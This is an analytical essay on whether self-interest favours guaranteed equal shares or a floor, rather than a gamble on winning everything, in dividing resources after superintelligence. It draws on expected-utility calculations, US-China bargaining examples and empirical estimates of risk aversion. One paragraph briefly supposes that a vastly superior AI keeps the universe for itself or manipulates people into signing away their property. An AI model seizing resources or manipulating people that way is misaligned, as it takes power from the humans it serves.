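# Self-interest and the sharing of resources after superintelligence

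## The question and the resources at stake

The self-interested argument for sharing the wealth of a world with superintelligent AI starts from a choice between two arrangements. The first guarantees a person one ten-billionth of all the matter and energy that humanity could ever reach, which is close to an equal share for everyone alive. The second gives them a one-in-a-million chance of owning everything, and otherwise nothing. On average, the gamble yields ten thousand times as much as the guarantee. A person who cares about nobody else may still want the guarantee, because a ten-billionth of the reachable universe could already provide almost anything they want from life, and the rest might add little. Philosophers call this kind of argument prudential because it appeals only to what is good for the person deciding.

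The choice arises in a future that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) set out in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They describe superintelligence as general artificial intelligence that far exceeds human cognitive abilities and can transform technology and the economy much faster than people are used to. In their scenario, cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and early systems may quickly build better ones. They assume that such machines will arrive, without arguing that they will.

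The gamble represents a contest to reach superintelligence first. A party has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to take control of nearly all resources even when everyone else resists. Bostrom and his co-authors claim only that such extreme concentration is more likely in a transition to superintelligence than under familiar conditions, not that it is likely. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one way it could happen. A single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unclaimed resources in the solar system, and so make the lead last.

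### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. It is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Nothing travels faster than light, and even light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured to where the galaxies are now, and calls everything inside it the affectable universe. This region contains less than 5 per cent of the currently observable galaxies, and the proportion is shrinking. The calculation depends on the standard cosmological model. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that the limits would need recalculating if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

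Spacecraft travel slower than light, so they can reach fewer galaxies than light can. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how many galaxies self-replicating probes could reach. These are small machines that land on an asteroid and build copies of themselves from local material. In their design, automatic machinery takes Mercury apart over about 31 years and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which supply the energy to launch probes directly at every galaxy within range. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far the probes could travel in an expanding universe at three launch speeds, then used the average density of bright galaxies to convert those distances into galaxy counts. The last column below divides their counts among ten billion people.

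| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest distance, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach | One person's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | about 1/86 of a galaxy |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | about 1/13 of a galaxy |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | about 2/5 of a galaxy |

The often-cited "four billion galaxies" is the number that the fastest probes could reach. The title of Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours" refers to how long the Sun would take to produce the energy for the most energy-intensive launch, assuming that each self-copying payload weighs 30 grams. Nobody can build such a payload today. With a 500-ton payload, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as a reasonable upper bound, the same launch would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output, still a trivial length of time compared with the journey.

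Estimates of the number of reachable stars vary more. Bostrom and his co-authors, citing Armstrong and Sandberg, give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, which implies that reachable galaxies have on average at most a tenth of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars that a radio signal sent now would ever pass. This is an upper limit, because spacecraft travel slower than light. If the stars were divided equally among ten billion people, each person would get between 100 million and 200 billion. One star like the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, around twenty trillion times the rate at which humanity now uses energy. Assuming there are no other civilisations, Bostrom and his co-authors estimate that all the reachable resources could support about 10³⁵ human lives over the remaining life of the universe, or 10²⁵ lives per person's share.

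Remote galaxies might not matter to a selfish person, because a probe would take billions of years to reach one and someone with an ordinary lifespan would never see a return. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that superintelligence may soon bring extreme life extension or suspended animation, and that people who expect to be around for a very long time have reason to care about very distant benefits. Without such techniques, a claim to a faraway galaxy is worth only what someone else will pay for it to a selfish owner.

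### Why anyone would turn down the better average

The standard way for economists to analyse a choice between a sure thing and a gamble is to compare the expected utility of each option. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, then multiply each utility by its probability and add the results. On this account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, and often to one with a somewhat higher average.

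House insurance is an everyday example of accepting a lower average to avoid a large loss. Suppose a household has $400,000, including a $300,000 house with a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year. Without insurance, the household ends the year with either $400,000 or $100,000, and with $397,000 on average. An insurer has to charge more than the $3,000 expected loss to stay in business, so a policy lowers the household's average wealth. Households still buy insurance because a dollar matters far more to them when they have $100,000 than when they have $400,000.

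How much more depends on how fast the value of extra resources falls, and a common formula captures this in one number, gamma (γ), the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The utility of an amount *c* is

*u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)*, or *u(c) = ln c* when γ is exactly 1.

When gamma is 0, value is linear, so twice as many resources are twice as good. When gamma is 1, every doubling adds the same value, whether it takes a person from one star to two or from a billion galaxies to two billion. When gamma is above 1, total value has a ceiling. For example, at a gamma of 2, utility is −1/*c*, which approaches zero as *c* grows but never reaches it, so a person who already has a good deal can gain only a small, fixed amount from all the other resources in the universe.

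The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. For the uninsured household with a gamma of 0, it is the average, $397,000, and the household will pay at most $3,000 for full cover. With a gamma of 1, the certainty equivalent drops to about $394,500 and the household will pay up to $5,500. With a gamma of 2, it drops to about $388,350 and the household will pay up to $11,650, nearly four times the expected loss.

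The choice between a tiny share of the universe and a chance at all of it has the same form, but it is harder to settle for two reasons. First, nobody has observed people choosing between amounts this large, and a gamma that fits choices about house insurance may not fit choices about galaxies. Second, the answer depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. At any gamma of 1 or more, the formula gives owning nothing a utility of minus infinity, so a person with that gamma would refuse every gamble that carried any risk of it. A real contest for resources would probably leave its losers with something.

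### What "broad sharing" can mean

People who favour broad sharing may mean different arrangements. One is a universal floor, which guarantees every person a minimum and leaves open who gets the rest. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output would give everyone $40,000 a year along with futuristic health care and other goods. They calculate that this would take a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. A handful of owners could receive the other 95 per cent and the floor would still be in place.

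Equal shares go much further, giving everyone the same amount of all the resources in question, however large the total becomes. The guarantee in the opening choice is an equal share. But an equal division may not stay equal. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay from July 2026, describes how post-Soviet Russia gave ordinary citizens shares in state companies, which most of them sold cheaply, so that within a decade control had passed to a few. As a remedy, the essay proposes shares of space that, for a thousand years, their owners may not sell, pledge or lease out.

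Ownership can also be wide without being equal. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the general abilities of a human) should have shareholders all over the world, with stakes that depend on how much each invests. *If stars were given out today*, a calculation on a personal website, illustrates how such a world might look by dividing the stars of the affectable universe in proportion to people's present wealth. Those with less than $10,000, about 40 per cent of the population, each receive on average the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the Milky Way's stars. Those with more than a million dollars receive around 2,500 times as much.

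Whether that last result is acceptable depends on a person's reasons for wanting to share. Someone with prudential reasons, who wants a large and certain amount for themselves, may have little objection. They get billions of stars, and the millionaires' share need not trouble them unless the millionaires can use it to take the rest. Moral reasons concern what people owe one another. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example that everybody on Earth would bear the risks of building superintelligence, whether or not they had agreed to it, so fairness requires that everybody receive some of the benefit. Institutional reasons concern how a society holds together, and above all whether any one party can come to dominate the others. A floor of $40,000 a year would meet a selfish person's fear of destitution but do almost nothing to prevent domination, since whoever held the other 95 per cent of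 the economy would have the means to withdraw the floor.

### Where the question came from, and what it assumes

The idea first became prominent in this field as a moral norm. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He saw it as a voluntary commitment that researchers and companies could make early on and that governments might later write into law and treaties. The paper with Dafoe and Flynn, whose first version dates from 2016, added the prudential consideration that most people would gain from something like an insurance scheme as long as nobody knows who will win.

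The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* prompted writers to take the matter up again in the summer of 2026, this time as a question of detailed design. *AI 2040* is a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The Project, a group of forecasters, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explained in *Introducing Plan A* that his colleagues had moved the question of how to divide space out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at a discussion of which type of auction to use to allocate galaxies.

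An essay criticising the scenario's epilogue argues that if people can trade claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, the distribution of wealth in the decade when AGI arrives will become permanent. It also disputes the premise of the prudential argument, because a thousand galaxies might support a life a thousand times as long as one galaxy does, and additional years of life may not lose value as additional floor space in a mansion does. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) addresses enforcement, which is difficult because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy may need millions of years to learn of the conquest.

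All these disputes assume that humans, or AI systems acting on their behalf, will still control the resources when they are divided, which some writers doubt. *On owning galaxies* raises the worry that a vastly superior AI would keep the universe for itself, or would find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. A commenter under it defends the survival of property rights as one scenario among many, but grants that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The possibility of losing control lowers the value of both the guarantee and the gamble. If the loss is equally probable and equally bad under both, it does not change which of them a self-interested person should prefer. It would change the comparison if an agreement to share made the loss of control more or less likely, for instance by slowing down a race.

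## Why a sure share can beat a chance at everything

Bostrom and colleagues argue, without a calculation, that people have self-interested reasons to support an insurance-like scheme. A short calculation shows whom this argument should persuade and how much it depends on the size of the prize.

### Insurance without an insurer

Bostrom and his co-authors distinguish two ways in which superintelligence could rearrange wealth and influence. Concentration makes the distribution more unequal, until at the extreme one nation, organisation or person owns everything. Permutation makes a party's present rank less predictive of its future rank. Several mechanisms could produce one or both. Income from capital is less evenly spread than wages, so machines that replace labour would favour the owners of capital. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fast technological change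 could ruin established firms and enrich people who had made lucky bets. A regime with automated police and surveillance could do without the support of the public or the wider elite, and so keep more for its own members.

Wealthy people normally protect themselves against upheaval by spreading their investments. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt this would be enough. Outsiders cannot buy into a secretive start-up, a country cannot quickly move its economy from one industry to another, and by the time investors recognise a new kind of asset, much of its growth may be over. Even a perfectly diversified investor could fall behind someone who had put everything into the right company.

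Bostrom and his co-authors argue that an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains from advanced AI would benefit people generally, provided they agree to it before the winner is known. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, although some places are likelier than others, and most people are risk averse about wealth. The paper borrows the term "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. With AI, the ignorance is real, though only partial. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, attributes similar advice to him, that rivals should begin collaborating early, while they do not know who will benefit most, even though few people take the project seriously at that stage. The reasoning is not specific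 to AI, and according to *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a commentary on the paper, the paper's points about allocation should apply to any technological revolution.

No insurance company could cover losses on this scale, but the people at risk can insure one another. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which one of two parties will end up with 100 units of resources and the other with 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. Each party's utility is the square root of what it owns (a gamma of 0.5). Each can expect 62.5 units on average, but the certainty equivalent of that gamble is only 56.25. If they agree to pool everything and split it equally, each gets 62.5 for certain. The improvement comes entirely from removing the risk and needs no outside resources. Such a deal is always available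 when the parties are risk averse and their fortunes do not rise and fall exactly together.

Bostrom and his co-authors extend the argument from wealth to power. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so even slight risk aversion is enough to favour the certain one. The same people might still accept a gamble with a far higher average, which is the kind a serious contender in a race for superintelligence faces.

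Most of humanity does not face that decision. If ten billion people each had the same chance of owning everything, an equal share would exactly match the average outcome of the gamble. In reality, a few heads of government, company founders and large investors hold nearly all the chances. A farmer in Bolivia has far less than one chance in ten billion, so even a farmer who is not risk averse would do better on average with an equal share than with the gamble. For the farmer, the scheme is closer to a gift than to insurance. The insurance argument is needed for the people who might win, because they would be giving something up.

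### The threshold probability

Suppose *N* people could divide a total of *W* equally. One unit is the fallback, the amount a loser keeps if there is no agreement, so *W* = 10²⁰ means the whole prize is 10²⁰ times the fallback. An agent with probability *p* of winning compares a certain *W/N* with a gamble that gives *W* with probability *p* and 1 otherwise.

Under logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1), the sure share is worth ln *W* − ln *N*. The gamble is worth *p* ln *W*, because ln 1 is zero and losing therefore adds nothing. The sure share is better when

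*p < 1 − ln N / ln W*.

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Above it, the agent would rather gamble.

With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. If *W* is 10²⁰, going from the fallback to owning everything takes twenty tenfold increases. An equal share among ten billion people is 10¹⁰ times the fallback, or ten of those increases, so it gives the agent half of the possible gain in utility. The agent would need a better than even chance of winning everything to turn the share down. If *W* is only 10¹², an equal share provides two of the twelve increases and the threshold is 1/6. If *W* is 10³⁰, it provides twenty of thirty and the threshold is 2/3.

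For any other gamma, the same comparison gives

*p < ((W/N)^(1−γ) − 1) / (W^(1−γ) − 1)*.

The table shows the threshold for ten billion people.

| Gamma | W = 10¹² | W = 10²⁰ | W = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.000009 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ |

An agent with linear values takes the gamble whenever its chance of winning is better than about one in *N*, almost regardless of the size of the prize. When gamma is between 0 and 1, the threshold rises a little as the prize grows, then levels off at *N^(γ−1)*. It levels off because an equal share is always the same fraction of the prize, and once the fallback is negligible, a fixed fraction of the prize provides a fixed fraction of its value. At a gamma of 0.5, one ten-billionth of the resources provides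 one hundred-thousandth of the value, whether the prize is a solar system or a billion galaxies.

A larger prize therefore keeps strengthening the case for equal shares only if gamma is at least 1. If gamma is exactly 1, the threshold rises slowly as the prize grows. Suppose that a loser keeps the average person's present energy supply and the prize is the output of 10²⁰ stars like the Sun. Then *W* is about 2 × 10⁴³ and the threshold is about 0.77. Raising it to 0.9 would take a *W* of 10¹⁰⁰. If gamma is 2, the threshold is already 0.99 when an equal share is a hundred times the fallback. When *W* is 10³⁰, an agent would gamble only if its chance of winning were within about 10⁻²⁰ of certainty.

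The formula also shows how risk averse a contender must be to prefer an equal share. If the prize is large enough to make the fallback negligible, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of owning everything should take the guarantee at any gamma above 0.4. The threshold rises to 0.9 for someone with a 10 per cent chance and to about 0.97 for someone with an even chance. The people most likely to win would therefore prefer an equal share only if their gamma is close to 1 or higher, and whether people are that risk averse over such large amounts is an empirical question.

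These numbers all apply to a case where one person takes everything. If a country of a billion people won and divided the prize equally among its citizens, each citizen would get only ten times as much as from an equal division of the world's resources. With logarithmic utility and a *W* of 10²⁰, a citizen should prefer the worldwide division unless the country's chance of winning is above 0.91. A ruler who expected to own the whole prize personally should prefer to race if that chance is above 0.5. On prudential grounds, a country's citizens may therefore have reason to share while their leader has reason to race, even when both have the same gamma and the same estimate of the odds.

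Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, uses logarithmic utility to argue that a thousandfold expansion of resources would weaken the motive for greed, because taking 90 per cent of the total would no longer seem much better than taking half. Under logarithmic utility, however, going from half to 90 per cent adds the same value at any scale, because it always multiplies the agent's resources by 1.8. But the agent has more to lose by trying as total resources grow. Suppose two rivals start with half each, and a failed attempt to take 90 per cent leaves the aggressor with what they had at the start. If total resources grow by half, the aggressor should accept up to a 59 per cent risk of failure. If total resources grow a thousandfold, the acceptable risk falls to 8 per cent.

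Drexler himself doubts that one logarithmic curve fits such a wide range. The curve implies that a person living on $100,000 a year should value a rise to $200,000 exactly as much as the difference between $100 million and $200 million, and he thinks most people would care far more about the first. If he is right, the logarithmic thresholds are too low for most people, and the case for a sure share is stronger than the formula implies.

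### What a floor costs the winner

Equal shares ask a great deal of a winner, who would keep one ten-billionth of the prize. A universal floor asks for much less. Suppose that everyone agrees to spend 1 per cent of a *W* of 10³⁰ on a floor for ten billion people and to let the winner keep the rest. Each person's floor is then 10¹⁸ times the fallback. Under logarithmic utility, an agent who wins loses about 0.01 units of utility by honouring the agreement, since ln(1/0.99) is about 0.01. An agent who loses gains ln 10¹⁸, or about 41.4. The floor is worth accepting when

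*(1 − p) × 41.4 > p × 0.01*,

which holds for any chance of winning below about 0.9998. Only an agent with less than about one chance in 4,000 of losing should refuse.

This also changes the result for agents with a gamma below 1. Suppose that a floor guarantees everybody ten times the fallback, whatever the size of the prize. An agent with a gamma of 0.5 and a *W* of 10¹² should accept it only if their chance of winning is below 0.00004, because the floor would use up a tenth of the prize. With a *W* of 10²⁰ the threshold is 0.30, and with 10³⁰ it is 0.99998. As the prize grows, a fixed floor takes a smaller fraction of it, so at any gamma above 0 the loss to the winner eventually becomes trivial. A vast prize can therefore make a very strong prudential case for a modest floor even where it does not strengthen the case for equal shares. This case does not persuade an agent with fully linear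 values, because to them each unit given up after winning matters as much as each unit received after losing, and the winner has to provide the floor for ten billion people.

Bostrom and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion without the formula. A poor country makes little difference by giving 0.1 per cent of its income in foreign aid instead of nothing. For an extremely rich country, the same 0.1 per cent could provide everyone in the world with an excellent quality of life, and raising it to 1 or even 10 per cent might add little of importance. They call a future with at least this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimous", after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. They argue that in such a rich world, keeping generosity above zero matters more than raising its average level.

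### What a loser would keep anyway

The prudential argument is weaker if the winner might be generous, because losing would then be less bad. With a prize of 10³⁰, logarithmic utility and ten billion people, the threshold for equal shares is 2/3. If the winner would voluntarily leave each loser 10¹⁵ of the original units, the prize is only 10¹⁵ times that fallback, and the threshold falls to 1 − 10/15, or 1/3. If the winner would leave each loser 10²⁰ units, as much as an equal share, a self-interested agent would have no reason to want the agreement.

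A larger prize also no longer favours the sure share if the winner's generosity grows in proportion to the prize. If the winner would always spend 0.1 per cent of everything on the rest of humanity, each loser gets a thousandth of an equal share. The prize, however large, is then 10¹³ times this fallback, so the threshold stays at 3/13, or about 0.23.

But a contender would have to be confident of this generosity to rely on it. If the winner is equally likely to give 0.1 per cent or nothing, the threshold for a prize of 10³⁰ is about 0.53. That is closer to the 0.67 for a winner who certainly gives nothing than to the 0.23 for one who certainly gives 0.1 per cent. Under logarithmic utility, falling from a comfortable floor to the bare fallback is such a large loss that even a moderate chance of it restores most of the case for a binding agreement.

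### A bargain between two powers

An early agreement would most likely be between a few governments or companies, and two contenders can agree on a split far more easily than ten billion people can. Forethought works through a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would fall back to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, which Forethought interprets as caring about the order of magnitude of what they control. Measured in powers of ten, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so an even chance of each is worth 2. Each side would therefore value the contest the same as a guaranteed 10², or 100, units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

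In this case *N* is 2 and *W* is 10⁴, so the threshold formula gives 1 − log 2 / log 10,000, or about 0.925. An even split therefore suits both countries as long as the American chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. A side that is further ahead would still accept a split, but only one that gives it more than half. The table gives the smallest amount that each side should accept at different odds. The last column is the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units to bargain over once both minimums are met.

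| Chance that the US wins | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The paper's appendix makes one small error in stating that, at any odds short of certainty, there is a deal both sides prefer to a contest. The two sides would hold 10,001 units between them after a contest, but the deal divides only 10,000, so no such deal exists when one side's chance of losing is below about one in 92,000. Letting the deal divide 10,001 units removes the exception, and the rest of the calculation is sound.

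The bargain is also less sensitive to gamma than a worldwide division is, because giving up half of the prize takes much less risk aversion than giving up all but a ten-billionth of it. At a gamma of 0.5, the even-odds contest is worth about 2,550 units to each side, half of what an even split offers, and each should accept the split at any chance of winning up to 0.70. However, a deal between two governments guarantees nothing to anyone outside them, or even to their own citizens.

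Forethought assumes that the two countries agree on the odds. Rivals often overestimate their own chances, but under logarithmic utility they can do so by a wide margin and still reach a deal. If each government believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 1,585 of the 10,000 units, so both demands could easily be met. A government would reject an even split only if it put its own chance above 92.5 per cent. Two governments with linear values could not agree if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100 per cent.

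The deal can also be worth signing when the other side might break it. Suppose a broken agreement would leave the betrayed side with only the fallback of 1 unit. At even odds in the contest, an even split is still worth signing if the other side is more than about 54 per cent likely to keep to it. Whether any arrangement could provide that much assurance is a separate problem.

The argument depends more on its assumption about what governments want. A government that mainly wanted to dominate its rival would not see 5,000 units as having most of the value of 10,000 if the rival also held 5,000. Drexler similarly concedes that the desire for power over other people remains a problem, though greater abundance can somewhat soften competition for status.

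A party with linear values can still gain from a deal if the other side is risk averse. If the United States had linear values and China logarithmic ones, a contest at even odds would be worth about 5,000 units to the United States and 100 to China. Any deal that gave the United States between roughly 5,001 and 9,900 units would be better for both than the contest. The party with linear values insures the other against losing and gets a larger share in return.

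The same kind of trade can protect people against uncertainty about how large the prize will be. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie's values are linear and Bob's are logarithmic. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and Annie agrees to give Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's certainty equivalent, the sure amount he would value as much as the gamble, rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A society with a mixture of satiable and linear values would therefore miss out on gains if it gave everyone an equal share and forbade them to trade risk.

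### Why waiting reduces the gain

Agreeing to share insures a party against losing, so a party that already knows it has won gains nothing for itself by sharing. Forethought argues that we should expect the surplus from sharing to shrink well before either side knows it has won, even when one side is already far ahead.

If both sides were rational and expected the American chance of winning to be higher next year, they would already have raised their estimate. News can move the estimate up or down, but the average of its possible future values must equal its present value. The surplus, however, falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance back toward even. Suppose the American chance is now 0.8 and news within a year will move it to either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 today. It would be 9,353 at 0.7 and 6,016 at 0.9,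 an average of 7,685.

Waiting can shrink the surplus and still benefit one side. If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, a deal today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States will get either 5,308 or 6,989. Because its utility is logarithmic, that gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,091, so the United States, as the leading side, would do better to wait. China would get either 4,692 or 3,011, which is worth only as much as a guaranteed 3,759. Forethought's solution is for the weaker side to offer better terms now. In this example, the United States needs at least 6,091 units to sign today and China needs at least 3,759, which leaves about 150 of the 10,000 units to spare. A split of 6,150 to 3,850 is better for both than waiting.

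Forethought measures the surplus in resources, although the two sides care about utility. The conclusion does not depend on this choice. Any rule for dividing the resources next year, depending on the news, would give each side some average amount. The two averages add up to the whole prize, so the parties could adopt them as a fixed division today. A risk-averse party prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average, so both sides would choose the fixed division over waiting. This proof works for any two risk-averse parties who agree on the probabilities, whatever their exact gamma.

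This argument assumes that people who wait will learn only who is going to win. They may also come to understand what they would be giving up, and Forethought treats the danger of hasty, irreversible decisions as the main objection to early agreements. A temporary deal is one compromise, but if one side has pulled ahead when it expires, the new terms will reflect that side's strength, and much of the insurance will be lost. In a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that the parties could instead agree on the general principles of exchange now and trust wiser decision-makers in the future to interpret them fairly. To preserve the insurance, those principles would have to fix the size of each side's share before anyone knows who has won, while leaving open what form it takes.

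## How quickly extra resources lose their value to a person

For anyone with a serious chance of winning, the case for an equal share depends largely on whether gamma is below or above 1. Economists have estimated gamma in many ways, and have found values both below and above 1.

### What economists have measured

One way to estimate gamma is to look at how people respond to higher wages. A pay rise makes each hour of work more rewarding, but it also makes the worker richer, so an extra dollar matters less. If gamma were high, the second effect would dominate and workers would cut their hours sharply whenever their pay went up, but they rarely do. Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, took 33 sets of estimates of how wages and other income affect work and calculated the gamma that each implied. The average was 0.71, with a range from 0.15 to 1.78. Those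 figures assume that working more does not change how much people enjoy spending. When he allowed for the largest change in enjoyment that the evidence supports, the average rose to 0.97.

Another method is to ask people how happy they are. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) compared reported happiness with household income in six surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. After adjusting for age, education, marriage, employment and other factors, it found that the best-fitting gamma for each survey was between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. At that value, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone on $10,000 a year as to someone on $100,000.

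Happiness scores could exaggerate gamma if people near the top of the scale understate further improvements. Layard and his co-authors tested for this and lowered their estimate only slightly, to 1.24. But their data contain little information about the very rich. Four of the surveys recorded income in bands, and the researchers gave everyone in the top band the same income, one and a half times the band's lower limit. They also left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for their circumstances, because many of those figures were probably wrong or temporary.

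Insurance and investment choices usually imply a much higher gamma. Layard and his co-authors cite a study of insurance purchases that put gamma above 10, and they note that explaining why shares earn so much more than safe bonds requires a gamma of about 30. But they also cite a study of game-show contestants who behaved almost as if gamma were 0.

*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) combines 1,021 estimates of gamma from 92 studies. All the studies used the consumption Euler equation to infer people's preferences from how they divide spending between the present and the future as the returns on their savings change. The raw average was 23, but much of that came from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that are statistically weak or contradict the theory, such as a negative gamma. The corrected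 average was 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance research. Studies of shareholders gave substantially lower values than studies of the general population.

The table applies these estimates to an equal division among ten billion people, with a prize 10²⁰ times what a loser would keep.

| Evidence | Gamma | Gamble if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| Labour supply (Chetty's average) | 0.71 | 0.0013 |
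| Labour supply (Chetty's upper figure) | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Saving and spending, economics research (Elminejad and colleagues) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Happiness surveys (Layard and colleagues) | 1.26 | 0.997 |
| Saving and investment, finance research (Elminejad and colleagues) | 2 to 7 | at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |

A contender with a one-in-ten chance of winning should gamble in the case shown in the first row and accept an equal share in all the others.

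Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the risks. A household with a mortgage cannot easily reduce its housing costs after a moderate loss of income, so it has to make deep cuts in everything else. After a very large loss, it moves somewhere cheaper and spreads the cuts more evenly. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* develops this explanation and estimates that gamma is about ten times higher for moderate changes in income than for large ones. If that is right, the low figures from labour supply are a better guide to a contest over galaxies than the high figures from insurance. Chetty suggests instead that expected utility theory does not describe people's choices under risk very well.

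### From household budgets to galaxies

The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that caution about small bets can imply absurd caution about large ones. Suppose that a person, however rich or poor, would turn down a coin toss that pays $110 for heads and costs $100 for tails. Then the average dollar of the $110 they might win is worth at most 10/11 as much to them as the average dollar of the $100 they might lose, so a dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value each time they become $210 richer. Once they are $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start. At that rate, all the money in the world could add no more to their utility than $2,310 would if every dollar kept its starting value. The person would refuse a coin toss that might cost them $1,700, whatever the prize for winning. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers that figure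 to $1,000.

Nobody behaves like this, so a curve fitted to small bets must be wrong for large ones. A household with $400,000 would need a gamma of about 360 to turn down the $100 coin toss. Economists disagree about the cause. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, extended the result to several rival theories of choice, so giving up expected utility is not enough to solve the problem. Others argue that the absurdity arises only if people judge a bet by its effect on their total wealth. On this view, described by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, people who judge a bet by the income it brings need not be so cautious about large stakes.

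Estimates from larger gambles are less affected by this problem, but they still cover a narrow range of incomes. *Dynamic Estimates Of The Arrow-Pratt Absolute And Relative Risk Aversion Coefficients* (2022) reviews a survey that asked people whether they would take a job with an even chance of doubling their lifetime income or cutting it by a third. Those who accepted were then asked about a possible cut of a half, and later three-quarters. Someone barely willing to accept an even chance of doubling or halving their income has a gamma of 1. The economist Claudia Sahm analysed the answers and found that people's gamma did not change as their wealth changed. That supports using a single gamma for the changes in wealth that occur in an ordinary life, but the survey offered at most twice a person's present income.

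Going from one person's present energy supply to the output of 10²⁰ stars takes about 43 tenfold increases. Even a survey whose incomes differ by a factor of a thousand covers only three of those increases. A person whose gamma is 1.26 at every income up to a million dollars a year might want almost nothing beyond that, or might find a use for energy that makes each further star as valuable as the last, and the survey results would be the same in either case.

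Whatever the shape of a person's utility curve, they should give up an equal share for a chance at everything only if their chance of winning is greater than the value of the equal share divided by the value of everything. Both values are measured relative to what they would keep if they lost. Someone with a 10 per cent chance should therefore gamble only if owning the whole universe would be more than ten times as good for them as owning a ten-billionth of it. Whether it would be depends on what they could do with the rest.

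### Wants that are soon met

Bostrom distinguishes satiable values, which modest resources can almost fully meet, from insatiable ones, which more resources can always serve better. Many selfish wants look satiable. A person can live in only one house at a time, eat only a few meals a day and pay attention to a limited number of friends. Some of what people want most, such as good health or freedom from fear, has a natural upper limit. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that an equal share of the cosmic endowment could support 10²⁵ human lives. It is hard to think of an ordinary want that would use up a noticeable part of that share.

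History gives some reason to doubt that extra resources quickly lose their value to a person. People in rich countries consume far more than their ancestors did, and most still spend nearly all their income on themselves, their families and their friends. Wealth has also created new wants, such as air travel. But even the richest people today lack things they would pay a great deal for, above all more years of healthy life. Their continued desire for money therefore does not show that they would still want more after technology had met those needs.

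### When resources buy years of life

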